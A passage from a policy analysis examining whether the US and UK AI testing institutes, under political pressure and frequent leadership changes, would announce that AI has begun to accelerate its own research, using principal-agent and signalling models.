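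Vagueness also makes a declaration riskier. If the official declares a threshold passed and is right by her own definition, a critic can still apply a stricter one and call the declaration false, so she may incur *C* anyway. An institute could avoid most of this risk by publishing its threshold and method before the evidence came in. Neither government's 2025 texts require that, and an official who expects trouble has a reason not to do it voluntarily.

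### What raises the cost in Washington

The best evidence that *K* is large in practice comes from three days in September 2026. On Saturday the 12th, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. One of his reasons was "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). An institute that declared self-acceleration would be confirming that ability.

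Trump replied on Sunday, telling reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were warning of dangers that wouldn't happen, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On Monday he went further, writing on social media that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes the end of the post: "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" He didn't say whom he meant by leakers, but an official with an unpublished finding might well wonder whether the threat covered them.

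Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump also grouped the warnings with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, and treated the calls for safety as an attack on his legacy. If the president sees the subject that way, an official can't count on him to treat a technical finding as purely technical.

Others around him were suspicious of the messengers. Vice President JD Vance found it odd that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and said that it felt like "a Trojan horse", as The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a 'hoax'* reports. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models were that scary, but to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. This matters to an institute because its evidence on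 self-acceleration would have to come largely from the same companies. Officials who suspected a trick by the developers could suspect the institute of having fallen for it. (Sacks also wrote, "I don't see what you see in the lab", which is about as good an argument for a government testing institute as anyone made that week.)

Trump's record is mixed, though. He used the word "hoax" for the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity, and a declaration of self-acceleration needn't claim either. He might even enjoy hearing that American AI had doubled the speed of American research. On the same Monday, he told a technology conference by phone that "we have to be a little bit careful", though he wasn't going to "stop an industry", according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI* reports that he said at a rally a month later that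 the technology could become too powerful and that people had to keep an eye on it.

That does more to make *K* uncertain than to make it small. An official who thinks a declaration is equally likely to bring her a loss of 8 or no loss should act as if the loss were 4, and she still needs to be more than 60% sure before making one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, is a less direct signal. The signatories agreed to four layers of checks: controls inside each company, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Axios summarized the terms as "Press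 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord's signatories agreed to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to keep them from hacking into systems unintentionally, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They did not name research automation as a danger. They also did not set up a common government-appointed auditor or agree on a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). If a company's auditor found self-acceleration, the finding would go to a committee of the company's own board.

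The Accord may discourage a declaration by CAISI a little. If the policy is that companies police themselves, a government institute that announces an alarming finding seems to be saying that the policy has failed. Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked in the Associated Press story what role government testing plays once developers are hiring their own evaluators, and an institute that is unsure of its role will probably hesitate to make a dramatic announcement. But the signatories also wrote that it might one day make sense to turn these steps into law, which suggests they don't want the subject dropped. The president's posts are much better evidence for a high *K* than the Accord is.

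A few days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and it reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An official who warned the White House through this force would be giving a body assigned to keep America ahead a reason to slow down.

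The evidence above is all from the US. The British case has less support and rests on the government's growth plans, its commercial agreements with developers, and Khlaaf's worry about evaluators who are too close to industry.

### Steering an agency without watching it

*Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) offers a theory of how politicians get agencies to do what they want without giving them orders. It starts from the principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here, the elected politicians) relies on an agent (the agency) to do a job but can't easily check how the agent does it. The politicians can watch the agency and reward or punish it, or they can design its procedures so that it tends to reach the decisions they would have wanted.

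Procedures appeal to politicians because they save effort. Two years later, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast restated the idea in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, arguing that politicians who get the procedures right don't have to monitor the agency's actions, "or even be aware of" them. Politicians can also rely on what the literature calls fire alarms, which are complaints from groups with a stake in the agency's work when it does something they dislike. The politicians then need only respond to the complaints.

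CAISI's arrangements fit this description fairly well. It shares its results with developers in confidence, so a developer would probably hear of an unwelcome finding before the public did and could call the president's advisers. But not all developers want a weak CAISI. OpenAI has told officials that it is important to preserve CAISI's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

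McCubbins and colleagues use a small model to explain why politicians would steer an agency beforehand when they could punish it afterwards. Three legislators have to set a policy by majority vote, and two of them strike a bargain. The agency then carries out a different policy, which becomes the starting point for any further vote. From there, a different pair of legislators may prefer a different bargain, so the original two can't count on getting their policy back, even if everyone sees exactly what the agency did. A declaration is an extreme case of the same problem, because no vote or order can make people forget an institute's announcement that AI has passed a threshold. A government that doesn't want to hear such an announcement therefore has to discourage it in advance.

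The model also suggests that pressure on CAISI would come from the president rather than Congress. Punishing an agency by law normally requires the House, the Senate and the president to agree, and on AI they don't. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that emergency regulation would lose the race to China, while members of both parties support a bill requiring that people be able to switch off any AI model. Some of those members would welcome a declaration. But the president doesn't need votes in Congress to replace the head of an executive agency who serves at his pleasure. McCubbins and colleagues therefore expect Congress to keep trying to protect agencies from undue presidential influence. Congress hasn't yet done so for CAISI, and Transformer argues that writing CAISI's role into law would at least help to insulate it.

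The theory has limits here. Its example is the Environmental Protection Agency, which makes binding rules under a statute, whereas CAISI makes no binding rules and has no statute of its own. Procedures also don't always steer agencies as intended. When Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, changed how it paid doctors, the agency in charge listened more to the doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to benefit.

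### The order nobody has found

One objection is that no one has produced an order telling CAISI or AISI to suppress a finding about research automation. The White House did stop CAISI's public reports in June 2026, but this applied to its model assessments in general. No one has shown that CAISI had a finding on self-acceleration to suppress.

People who take the pessimistic view can reply that their argument never depended on an order to stay silent. If an official puts the harm a declaration would do her at 8, and she is 80% sure the declaration would be true, then under the rule above she says nothing, and there is no memo for a journalist to find. She may also hold back much earlier. If she doubts that she could ever be 87% sure, she has little reason to define a threshold, ask developers for their training records, or assign staff to the question for a year. The institute's officials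 can then truthfully say that they have no finding to suppress.

Some federal employees do behave this way, according to Cohen (2025), in *Whistleblowers shun office that's supposed to protect them*. The Office of Special Counsel protects federal employees who report wrongdoing. Trump dismissed its head early in his second term and nominated a self-described loyalist to replace him. The Senate hadn't confirmed the nominee when a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers since the 1970s said that some of his clients were already reluctant to go ahead because they were scared of what loyalists at the office might do. The office said it didn't share these concerns. The evidence is a handful of interviews, mostly with people who had reason to be worried, and they described some whistleblowers going to Congress or the press instead of keeping quiet. Still, it shows people changing their plans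 because of what somebody might do to them.

A smaller sign, closer to CAISI, is that the two former officials who told the Associated Press about the new reporting arrangement would speak only anonymously, to spare current staff from repercussions. They evidently thought that even describing who reports to whom was likely to bring repercussions.

Nobody has seen an order, but that is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because the administration has withheld documents about AI testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary framework to a nonprofit that sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

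An institute's silence is also weak evidence that it was ordered not to make a declaration. An institute that holds back out of fear looks the same from outside as one that has looked carefully and found nothing worth declaring. This makes it hard to test the view that the mandates discourage a declaration. If silence supports that view with or without an order, it is hard to see what kind of silence would count against it.

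Evidence other than silence could help show whether officials are holding back because they anticipate the political consequences of a declaration. If they are, former staff should say things about self-acceleration that current staff won't. Officials should be more willing to publish unflattering results about Chinese models than about American ones, since the political risk is lower. They should prefer measurements to declarations, and private briefings to both. If the president changed his mind about AI and *K* fell, they should make a declaration fairly soon, even if the evidence had changed little. If officials instead said much the same in public as in private, whichever country's models they were discussing, it would be more reasonable to think that they simply weren't sure.

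## The case that the mandates leave room for a declaration, or matter little

The Action Plan pleased several people who work on AI risks. On the day it came out, Bullock (2025), of the legal think tank the Institute for Law and AI, put the section on testing frontier models at the top of his list in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*. He thought that giving the government the staff, expertise and powers to guard against the risks from these models "should be a bipartisan priority". Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) were excited to see CAISI named so often, since its survival had been in doubt only weeks before. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had been just as positive when Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*,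 quotes him as saying that innovation and security "must go hand in hand".

None of them was talking about AI that does AI research. Bullock's examples were cyberattacks and weapons, and Carson's were security vulnerabilities and foreign models. But their reasons extend fairly easily to AI research. A government that cares about security needs to know when AI starts to speed up its own development, and it is more likely to believe testers who share its aims. The mandates may also matter little either way, since the developers hold the evidence and nobody has to act on what an institute says.

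### What a government in a race needs to know

Oliver Guest of IAPS recalled that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, caught many American policymakers off guard, although some public sources had pointed out its importance months earlier. He welcomed the plan's monitoring of foreign projects because leaders with more warning can plan their response.

Self-acceleration would make that kind of surprise more damaging. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind its American rival, and AI can add eight months of progress at the old pace to a developer's year (a crude figure for Anthropic based on METR's estimate). If only the Chinese developer gets that help, it will be two months ahead within a year. If only the American developer gets it, the American lead will grow to 14 months in the same time.

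Some people whose thinking is close to the administration's already treat the subject as urgent. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, has adopted the president's vocabulary by renaming its AI programme "Super Intelligence Policy". Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* calls the prospect of AI automating its own research "an urgent question of national readiness". Trump has also acted on a security risk before. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, "seemingly in reaction" to what such models could do for hackers, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the law firm is right about his motive, a president who dislikes regulation can still respond to a danger when it is presented to him as a security matter.

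All this gives a government good reason to detect self-acceleration but much less reason to announce it. A secret briefing would give the president everything he needed for the race, while a public finding would also inform Beijing. The new Super Intelligence Force looks better suited to briefings than to announcements. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it has 120 days to report to Trump, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

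An official might warn the president that AI has begun to speed up its own development, hoping he would slow it down, but he might speed it up instead. If AI adds eight months' worth of progress to every year, a one-year pause gives up 20 months of progress at the old rate instead of 12. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House promises to win the race for super intelligence and predicts that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and collect the rewards. A president who believes that could easily take a finding of self-acceleration as a reason to build more data centres. But faster progress is also the source of the danger. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, warns that a speed-up could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test the safeguards.

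So an official might keep quiet without being afraid of anyone. If she expected the government to respond by racing harder, she could conclude that the world was safer if it didn't know. (She would be taking a lot on herself, and the developers might tell the president anyway.)

A government in a race would need publicity for some responses, though. It can hardly ask Congress for a large sum, or persuade its allies to change their policies, without discussing the reason. Guest and his colleague Joe O'Brien also thought that the White House's focus on beating China played down a danger the two countries share, which is powerful AI that no human controls. They suggested that both might agree to keep features that make today's systems easier to control, such as reasoning written out in human language. A public finding would make such an agreement easier to explain at home. But this argument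 applies only if a government wants to cooperate with its rival.

### A warning from an unlikely source

The idea that a pro-innovation government would believe its own institute is more persuasive. Unnamed people told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump might help CAISI, by which they meant its prominence and funding. It might also make CAISI's warnings more credible. Trump's circle could dismiss Amodei in September partly because they suspected his motives, and it would be harder to dismiss warnings from officials they had told to promote American AI.

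In political science, *The value of biased information* (Calvert 1985) found that a rational decision maker with imperfect advice can be sensible to consult people who already lean her way. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy and explains why. If an adviser known to favour a plan recommends against it, the leader learns that something must be seriously wrong with it. She would learn less from a neutral adviser's objection.

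Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built a small model on Calvert's. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a minister must decide whether AI development should go ahead at full speed. She leans towards it by 4 points. Its true merits are equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to +10, but only her adviser can see them. He adds his own leaning to the merits and says "go" if the total is above zero and "stop" if it is below.

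If he shares her leaning of 4, he says "stop" only when the merits are below −4. The merits then average −7, so she expects 4 − 7 = −3 from the project and stops it. If he instead leans against the project by 4, he says "stop" whenever the merits are below +4. The merits then average −3, so she expects 4 − 3 = +1 and goes ahead. She will ignore him even when the merits are −9, because he would give the same warning if the merits were much better.

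On this reasoning, ministers who want growth would listen to a warning from an institute full of enthusiasts, and might well ignore the same warning from the kind of institute that AI safety advocates would design. But enthusiasts would have a hard time reassuring anyone who doesn't share their enthusiasm, and sceptics would find it easier. Suppose Parliament leans against the project by 5. "Go" from the enthusiast means only that the merits are above −4, an average of +3, which is too low to win Parliament over. "Go" from the sceptic means that they are above +4, an average of +7, which is enough. Letterie and Swank therefore find that a minister who has to persuade a doubtful parliament should choose an adviser closer to parliament's view, even though she learns less from him.

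Voters seem to discount advice that matches its source's known leaning. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that a left-leaning newspaper's endorsement of the Democrat influenced voters less than the same endorsement from a neutral or right-leaning paper, and that right-leaning papers' endorsements of Republicans were likewise less influential. But readers have usually had years to learn which way their newspaper leans, and few people could say which way CAISI does.

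A more serious problem is that the adviser in the model loses nothing by saying "stop". *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009), an article in the Journal of Politics, uses a different model to make the opposite point, that if a policymaker is biased enough, the information others give him takes on his bias. An enthusiast who changes her mind is very persuasive, but if she is an official who fears for her job, she may never tell anyone.

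### What silence would be worth

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a well-informed speaker and a listener want somewhat different things, the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The more similar their preferences, the more the speaker can tell the listener.

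Suppose the speed-up from AI is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants its response to equal the speed-up, while the institute wants the response to be 0.1 lower. The institute can then make only two statements that people will believe, "low" and "high", with the border between them at 0.7. (At that border the institute prefers a response of 0.6, which is halfway between the public's responses to the two statements, 0.35 and 0.85, so it gains nothing by misreporting.) "High" is fairly precise because it covers only the top 30% of the scale, but "low" covers the other 70%. If the institute wanted a response 0.25 lower, people would do best to ignore both statements.

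A declaration may have serious consequences for the official who makes it, so it isn't cheap talk, but the same asymmetry appears. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has passed some published threshold. In 1,000 such situations, AI has passed the threshold in 300. An institute under no political pressure declares this in 80% of those 300 cases and wrongly declares it in 10% of the other 700. It makes 240 true declarations and 70 false ones, so a listener who hears a declaration should be 77% sure that AI has passed the threshold. The institute is silent in the remaining 690 situations, and AI has passed the threshold in 60 of them, so silence should lower her estimate to 9%.

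The table repeats the calculation for two other institutes. One works for a government that discourages declarations, and the other for a government that wants a warning, perhaps because it hopes to regulate. All the rates are made up for illustration.

| Institute | Declares when true | Declares when false | Listener's belief after a declaration | Listener's belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
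| Under no pressure | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Discouraged from declaring | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
| Encouraged to warn | 90% | 40% | 49% | 7% |

The discouraged institute's declarations are the most convincing of the three, because its officials know they will suffer for making one and so do it only on very strong evidence. But it makes a declaration in only 67 of the 1,000 situations and misses 240 of the 300 in which it should have. When it makes none, the listener's estimate of the chance that AI has begun to speed up its own development falls only from 30% to 26%. The main harm of political pressure is therefore that the institute's silence becomes very little evidence either way.

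Declarations lose value when an institute is encouraged to make them. A declaration from such an institute leaves the listener at about even odds (49%), while the institute's silence is the most reassuring in the table. Anyone who thinks that Andy Burnham wanted a warning from AISI therefore has reason to discount it, though 49% is still well above 30%.

The 90% figure assumes that pressure eliminates a larger share of false alarms than of true ones. That would follow if each official required more certainty before speaking, as the rule about political consequences implies. But pressure can also keep staff away from the subject, which might eliminate three quarters of both kinds. The institute would then declare in 20% of true cases and 2.5% of false ones. A declaration would leave the listener 77% confident, the same as for an institute under no pressure, and the listener would still learn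 nothing useful from silence.

Most listeners also don't know whether an institute is free to make a declaration or discouraged from making one. If a listener thinks the two are equally likely, her probability that AI has begun to speed up its own development should be 80% after a declaration and 18% after silence. Her doubts about the institute's independence don't weaken a declaration, but they make silence about half as reassuring as it would be if she knew the institute was free.

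An institute's silence becomes informative when outsiders know that it has a result. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from situations in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it. Test results are closer to the second kind. If people knew that CAISI had finished measuring how much AI was speeding up its own development at some developer, they would expect it to publish a reassuring result and would take silence as bad news. An institute avoids this suspicion if it never starts a measurement or never says that it has started one.

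### Whether the mandate is what stops them

Even if both governments told their institutes to declare self-acceleration as soon as they found it, the institutes would still have to find it, and developers hold nearly everything they would need to do so. Oscar Delaney of IAPS pointed out in July 2025 that the White House planned much scrutiny of foreign developers but little transparency from American ones, whose unreleased models might be ahead of anything abroad.

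Not much had changed by late 2026. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described an October report on developers' work towards self-improving AI as "a rare look". When AISI wrote to the prime minister in November, it had data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. But according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI acknowledged in the letter that many of its figures were the developers' own internal estimates. AISI also told the prime minister that companies were using their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and might never release some. A government that tests models shortly before release would learn about the speed-up late, or only after the model it was testing had helped to build the next one.

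Outside evaluators have the same problem, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. The Associated Press points out that the companies can also limit evaluators' access or stop using them. The Super Intelligence Force may consider whether developers should be legally required to notify the government of certain events. The reported list includes security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, but not research automation.

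A simple calculation suggests that the mandates matter even when good evidence is hard to get. Suppose an institute has a 20% chance of getting good enough evidence of a real speed-up, a 20% chance of declaring it if it does, and a 50% chance that anyone then acts. A real speed-up would then lead to action 2% of the time. If the government stopped discouraging the institute, and the chance of a declaration rose to 80%, the total would be 8%. Raising the chance of getting evidence to 80% instead would also give 8%, and doing both would give 32%. Poor evidence would make the mandate irrelevant only if the chance of getting good evidence were close to zero, and METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's data suggest that it isn't. The mandate also affects the evidence, because a government that wanted to know could require developers to provide their records. Neither the US nor the UK government has done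 so.

A declaration from CAISI might have had as little effect as METR's finding, which had been public for about a month when the Super Intelligence Force met the AI companies in early December. To carry out September's voluntary accord, the companies set deadlines of the end of the year for hiring the outside auditors and 31 January 2027 for the independent committee to meet. Trump still didn't share the fears about AI and maintained that nobody could put the brakes on it, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*.

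An institute's declaration would also have to compete with other people's claims. In September, OpenAI wrote that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today", as Mint reported. Two months later, the blogger Linch (2026) wrote in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the world was in the "early-to-middle stages" of RSI. They were using different definitions, but a busy minister might understandably think that the experts simply disagreed.

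Leaders can also bypass an institute and ask the developers. Two days before AISI's warning came out, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader choosing between an adviser who shares her politics but knows less and one who knows more but is more biased. She may do best to drop the ally if that keeps the better-informed adviser truthful. By analogy, a leader could do better without the institute if that kept the developers truthful.

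But Burnham didn't drop AISI. He set up his cabinet committee and called for an international agreement on the day AISI's letter came out, 25 days after METR's finding became public. This doesn't prove that the letter caused him to act, since the calls to Amodei and Hassabis may have influenced him as much, but it makes it hard to argue that official warnings have no effect.

### Where the views part

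People who disagree about the mandates should expect different things to have happened at the two institutes, and much of this is on record.

They differ on appointments, for example. If a warning needs trust to be heard, an institute gains when its head has the confidence of the president or prime minister. If fear keeps officials quiet, a head whom the president can dismiss at will is a large part of the problem. If the real limit is evidence, what matters is whether the head can get developers to open their records.

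Being close to power might bring an institute more money, as some people hope it will for CAISI, or it might make officials afraid of losing what they have. More money would also do little to improve the evidence if developers still decided what to share.

If ministers or the White House can hold back a finding, outsiders can't infer anything from the lack of an announcement. This matters most to people whose main concern is being able to draw conclusions from an institute's silence. People who rely on the race argument can worry less about it, since the president would know either way, but they then have to explain how anyone else would find out.

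The institutes' statements about research automation are the most direct test of whether their mandates keep them from speaking. If a growth or security mandate is enough to stop an institute from speaking, AISI and CAISI should both have said little. If only one has spoken plainly, the cause must be something the two don't share.

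## Do appointments decide what the institutes say?

Both directors who have left AISI since August 2025 moved to other senior posts in the British government. At CAISI, the White House removed a new director within a week in April 2026, and his successor lasted three months. If fear of dismissal decides what an institute says, CAISI should be more timid than AISI, and on the whole it has been. But the institutes differ in other ways too, so it matters when and why each director left.

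### From Kelly to Raman

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. Senior officials often leave when a new administration begins, so her departure is weak evidence that appointments decide what the institute says.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Reports differ on whether he took up the post. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Washington Post, whose anonymous sources said that he started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department picked somebody else.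 Mitchell's article at first said that he would leave CAISI, and a note at the end records the change.

The job went instead to Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit, as MeriTalk reports. He resigned in July. A Commerce official then said that the appointment had always been meant to be temporary and that a successor would be named within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In April, though, the department had described him simply as "the next Director".

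NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the administration hadn't disclosed why Fall resigned, and no reason seems to have come out since. The job was temporary, which would explain why he left at some point, but not why he left before there was a replacement.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting director of CAISI ever since. He is an engineer from Purdue University who researched atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing, according to *Movers and Shakers* (2026), a newsletter from the American National Standards Institute. The Senate confirmed him in May and he was sworn in on 30 June, so he had led NIST for a month at most when he also took on CAISI. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader, and there is no sign that one was appointed by early December.

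### Why Burns lost the job

The best-known explanation for Burns's removal is hostility to Anthropic. The company had told the Pentagon that its models couldn't be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a "supply chain risk". The Post's sources said that officials were concerned about Burns's time at Anthropic. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company.

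A Commerce Department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to go another way. This explanation doesn't contradict the first, since the official didn't say why the department had changed direction.

The department's official didn't cite a conflict of interest, which would have been the most respectable reason. Burns would have been in charge of testing models from Anthropic, his former employer, perhaps while he still had a financial interest in the company. But there are ordinary remedies for this, such as having a deputy handle everything to do with Anthropic. Burns's career was also no secret when the department chose him. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's story, the White House acted once it "realized" where he had worked, which suggests that the department hadn't properly consulted the White House.

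Hostility to Anthropic seems the most likely explanation for Burns's dismissal, although the evidence comes mostly from one newspaper's anonymous sources. He hadn't been in the job long enough to produce a finding, so he wasn't dismissed for one.

Burns's removal could still affect what CAISI can find out about self-acceleration. Many of the people who know how to read developers' training records have worked for a developer, so CAISI has fewer experts to choose from if a job at the wrong company disqualifies a candidate. But it might get a more persuasive director. If Burns had told the president that AI was speeding up its own development, people around Trump could have dismissed him as repeating Amodei's opinion. They would have had more trouble saying that of Fall, who had served in a previous Trump administration.

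### Who manages CAISI

Formally, CAISI's director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary. Raman currently holds both the CAISI and NIST posts. In practice, the White House has also been involved. Around April, Lutnick invited two of its officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. This comes from CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of a report by The Information from 12 October. Burns was also removed in April, though nobody has publicly connected the two events.

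Senator Ted Budd seems to have known by June that Cairncross and Kratsios were the people to ask about the halt to CAISI's public reports. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) shows that he wrote to them and not to Fall.

The October plan was to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. The informal reporting line the Associated Press described in November sounds looser than the October plan.

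Informal influence is harder for outsiders to examine than formal authority. If a written order gave Kratsios the power to approve CAISI's findings, Congress could ask for the order and question him about how he had used it. If he only hears about findings early and makes suggestions, there may be no document to ask for. As science adviser, he also has to propose a new legal definition of "Super Intelligence", so an official might bring him a draft declaration whose key term he was about to redefine.

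Informal reporting lines also depend on who holds the office. Trump replaced Cairncross in November with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person familiar with the change as saying that Cairncross had lacked the credentials for the job, and that replacing him was one of the first tasks of Stephen Miller, the new White House chief of staff. So one of the two men CAISI's officials were supposed to report to was gone within about two months of the plan becoming public.

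Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. None of the four comes from CAISI, NIST or the Commerce Department. Clayton is a former federal prosecutor and former chairman of the financial markets regulator. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in a television interview in September, he called the technology a "national security issue" and rejected a pause because other countries would carry on.

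Under its charter, the Force is to review the risks of AI and how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend how agencies could respond better with their existing powers (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). That makes it a plausible place to send a finding about self-acceleration, if not to announce one. When the Associated Press asked the White House about CAISI, the White House gave no specific answers and sent only a statement about both the Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science council.

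An official at CAISI could now take a finding to the Commerce Department, to the two White House offices that help to manage her centre, or to Clayton. More recipients are good for getting a warning to the president and bad for getting it to the public. Suppose that three offices each have to agree before CAISI publishes something, and that each agrees 80% of the time. The finding then comes out about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). But if any one of them can pass it to the president, and each does so 80% of the time, he hears of it in more than 99% of cases. (This treats the three as deciding independently, which is generous, and nobody has said that all of them have a veto.)

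### AISI's three directors

AISI has changed directors nearly as often. Oliver Ilott, its founding director, was promoted in August 2025 to interim director general for AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. His official page, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists both "AI opportunities" and AISI among his responsibilities. So the civil servant above the institute was responsible for both growth and security, much as the minister was.

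His replacement was Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the appointment as a step towards defence and away from safety. Somebody from an intelligence agency might well prefer briefings to announcements, but Beaumont's description of the job, in Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, could support either. He wanted AISI to anticipate threats and build the evidence that lets a government act. He also wanted it to "resist false certainty", which is sound advice but also gives AISI a good reason to delay an announcement.

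Beaumont was "interim" for about eleven months, then returned to GCHQ. In August 2026, Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. UKTN also described the science department as "now scrapped", although AISI's website still listed the institute as part of it at the end of November. Burnikell is an insider who, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, was head of safety in the taskforce that became AISI and later led its research and evaluation teams.

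De Zoete's appointment is the more interesting one. He had been an adviser to a Conservative education secretary and digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. He then advised Rishi Sunak on AI in 2023 and 2024, when he led the creation of AISI. He has also invested his own money in more than a hundred start-ups. In March 2026, the Labour government made him its part-time adviser on AI and investment, to attract investors and help British technology companies grow. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department, when asked, didn't say whether it had advertised that post or considered anyone else, but insisted that it had followed the rules for civil service recruitment. There seems to be no public account of how the government chose him to direct AISI five months later.

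Three months after de Zoete took over as director, he and Burnikell signed the warning to the prime minister. His previous job, which had a growth brief, would have suggested a director who was good at reassuring investors, though his earlier part in founding AISI might have been a better guide. So a director's past work on growth doesn't reliably predict what he will say. But because the prime minister's own office published the letter, it can't show whether de Zoete would have gone ahead against the government's wishes.

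The investor Ian Hogarth was chair when Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025. AISI has also had a vice-chair since this autumn, whose previous combination of jobs was more unusual.

### The adviser with two jobs

Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer, responsible for much of its technical work, when she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI in August 2025. She reported directly to him and to the technology secretary. According to the government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, her brief covered both preparing for the effects of "transformative AI" and harnessing AI for economic growth.

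A warning could hardly have had a shorter route to the prime minister. If AISI's testers had concluded that AI was speeding up its own development, Leung could have explained it to the prime minister herself, in technical detail, without waiting for a department to agree on a summary. She would also have known which decisions were coming up and when a finding would be useful, which a director outside those discussions usually has to guess.

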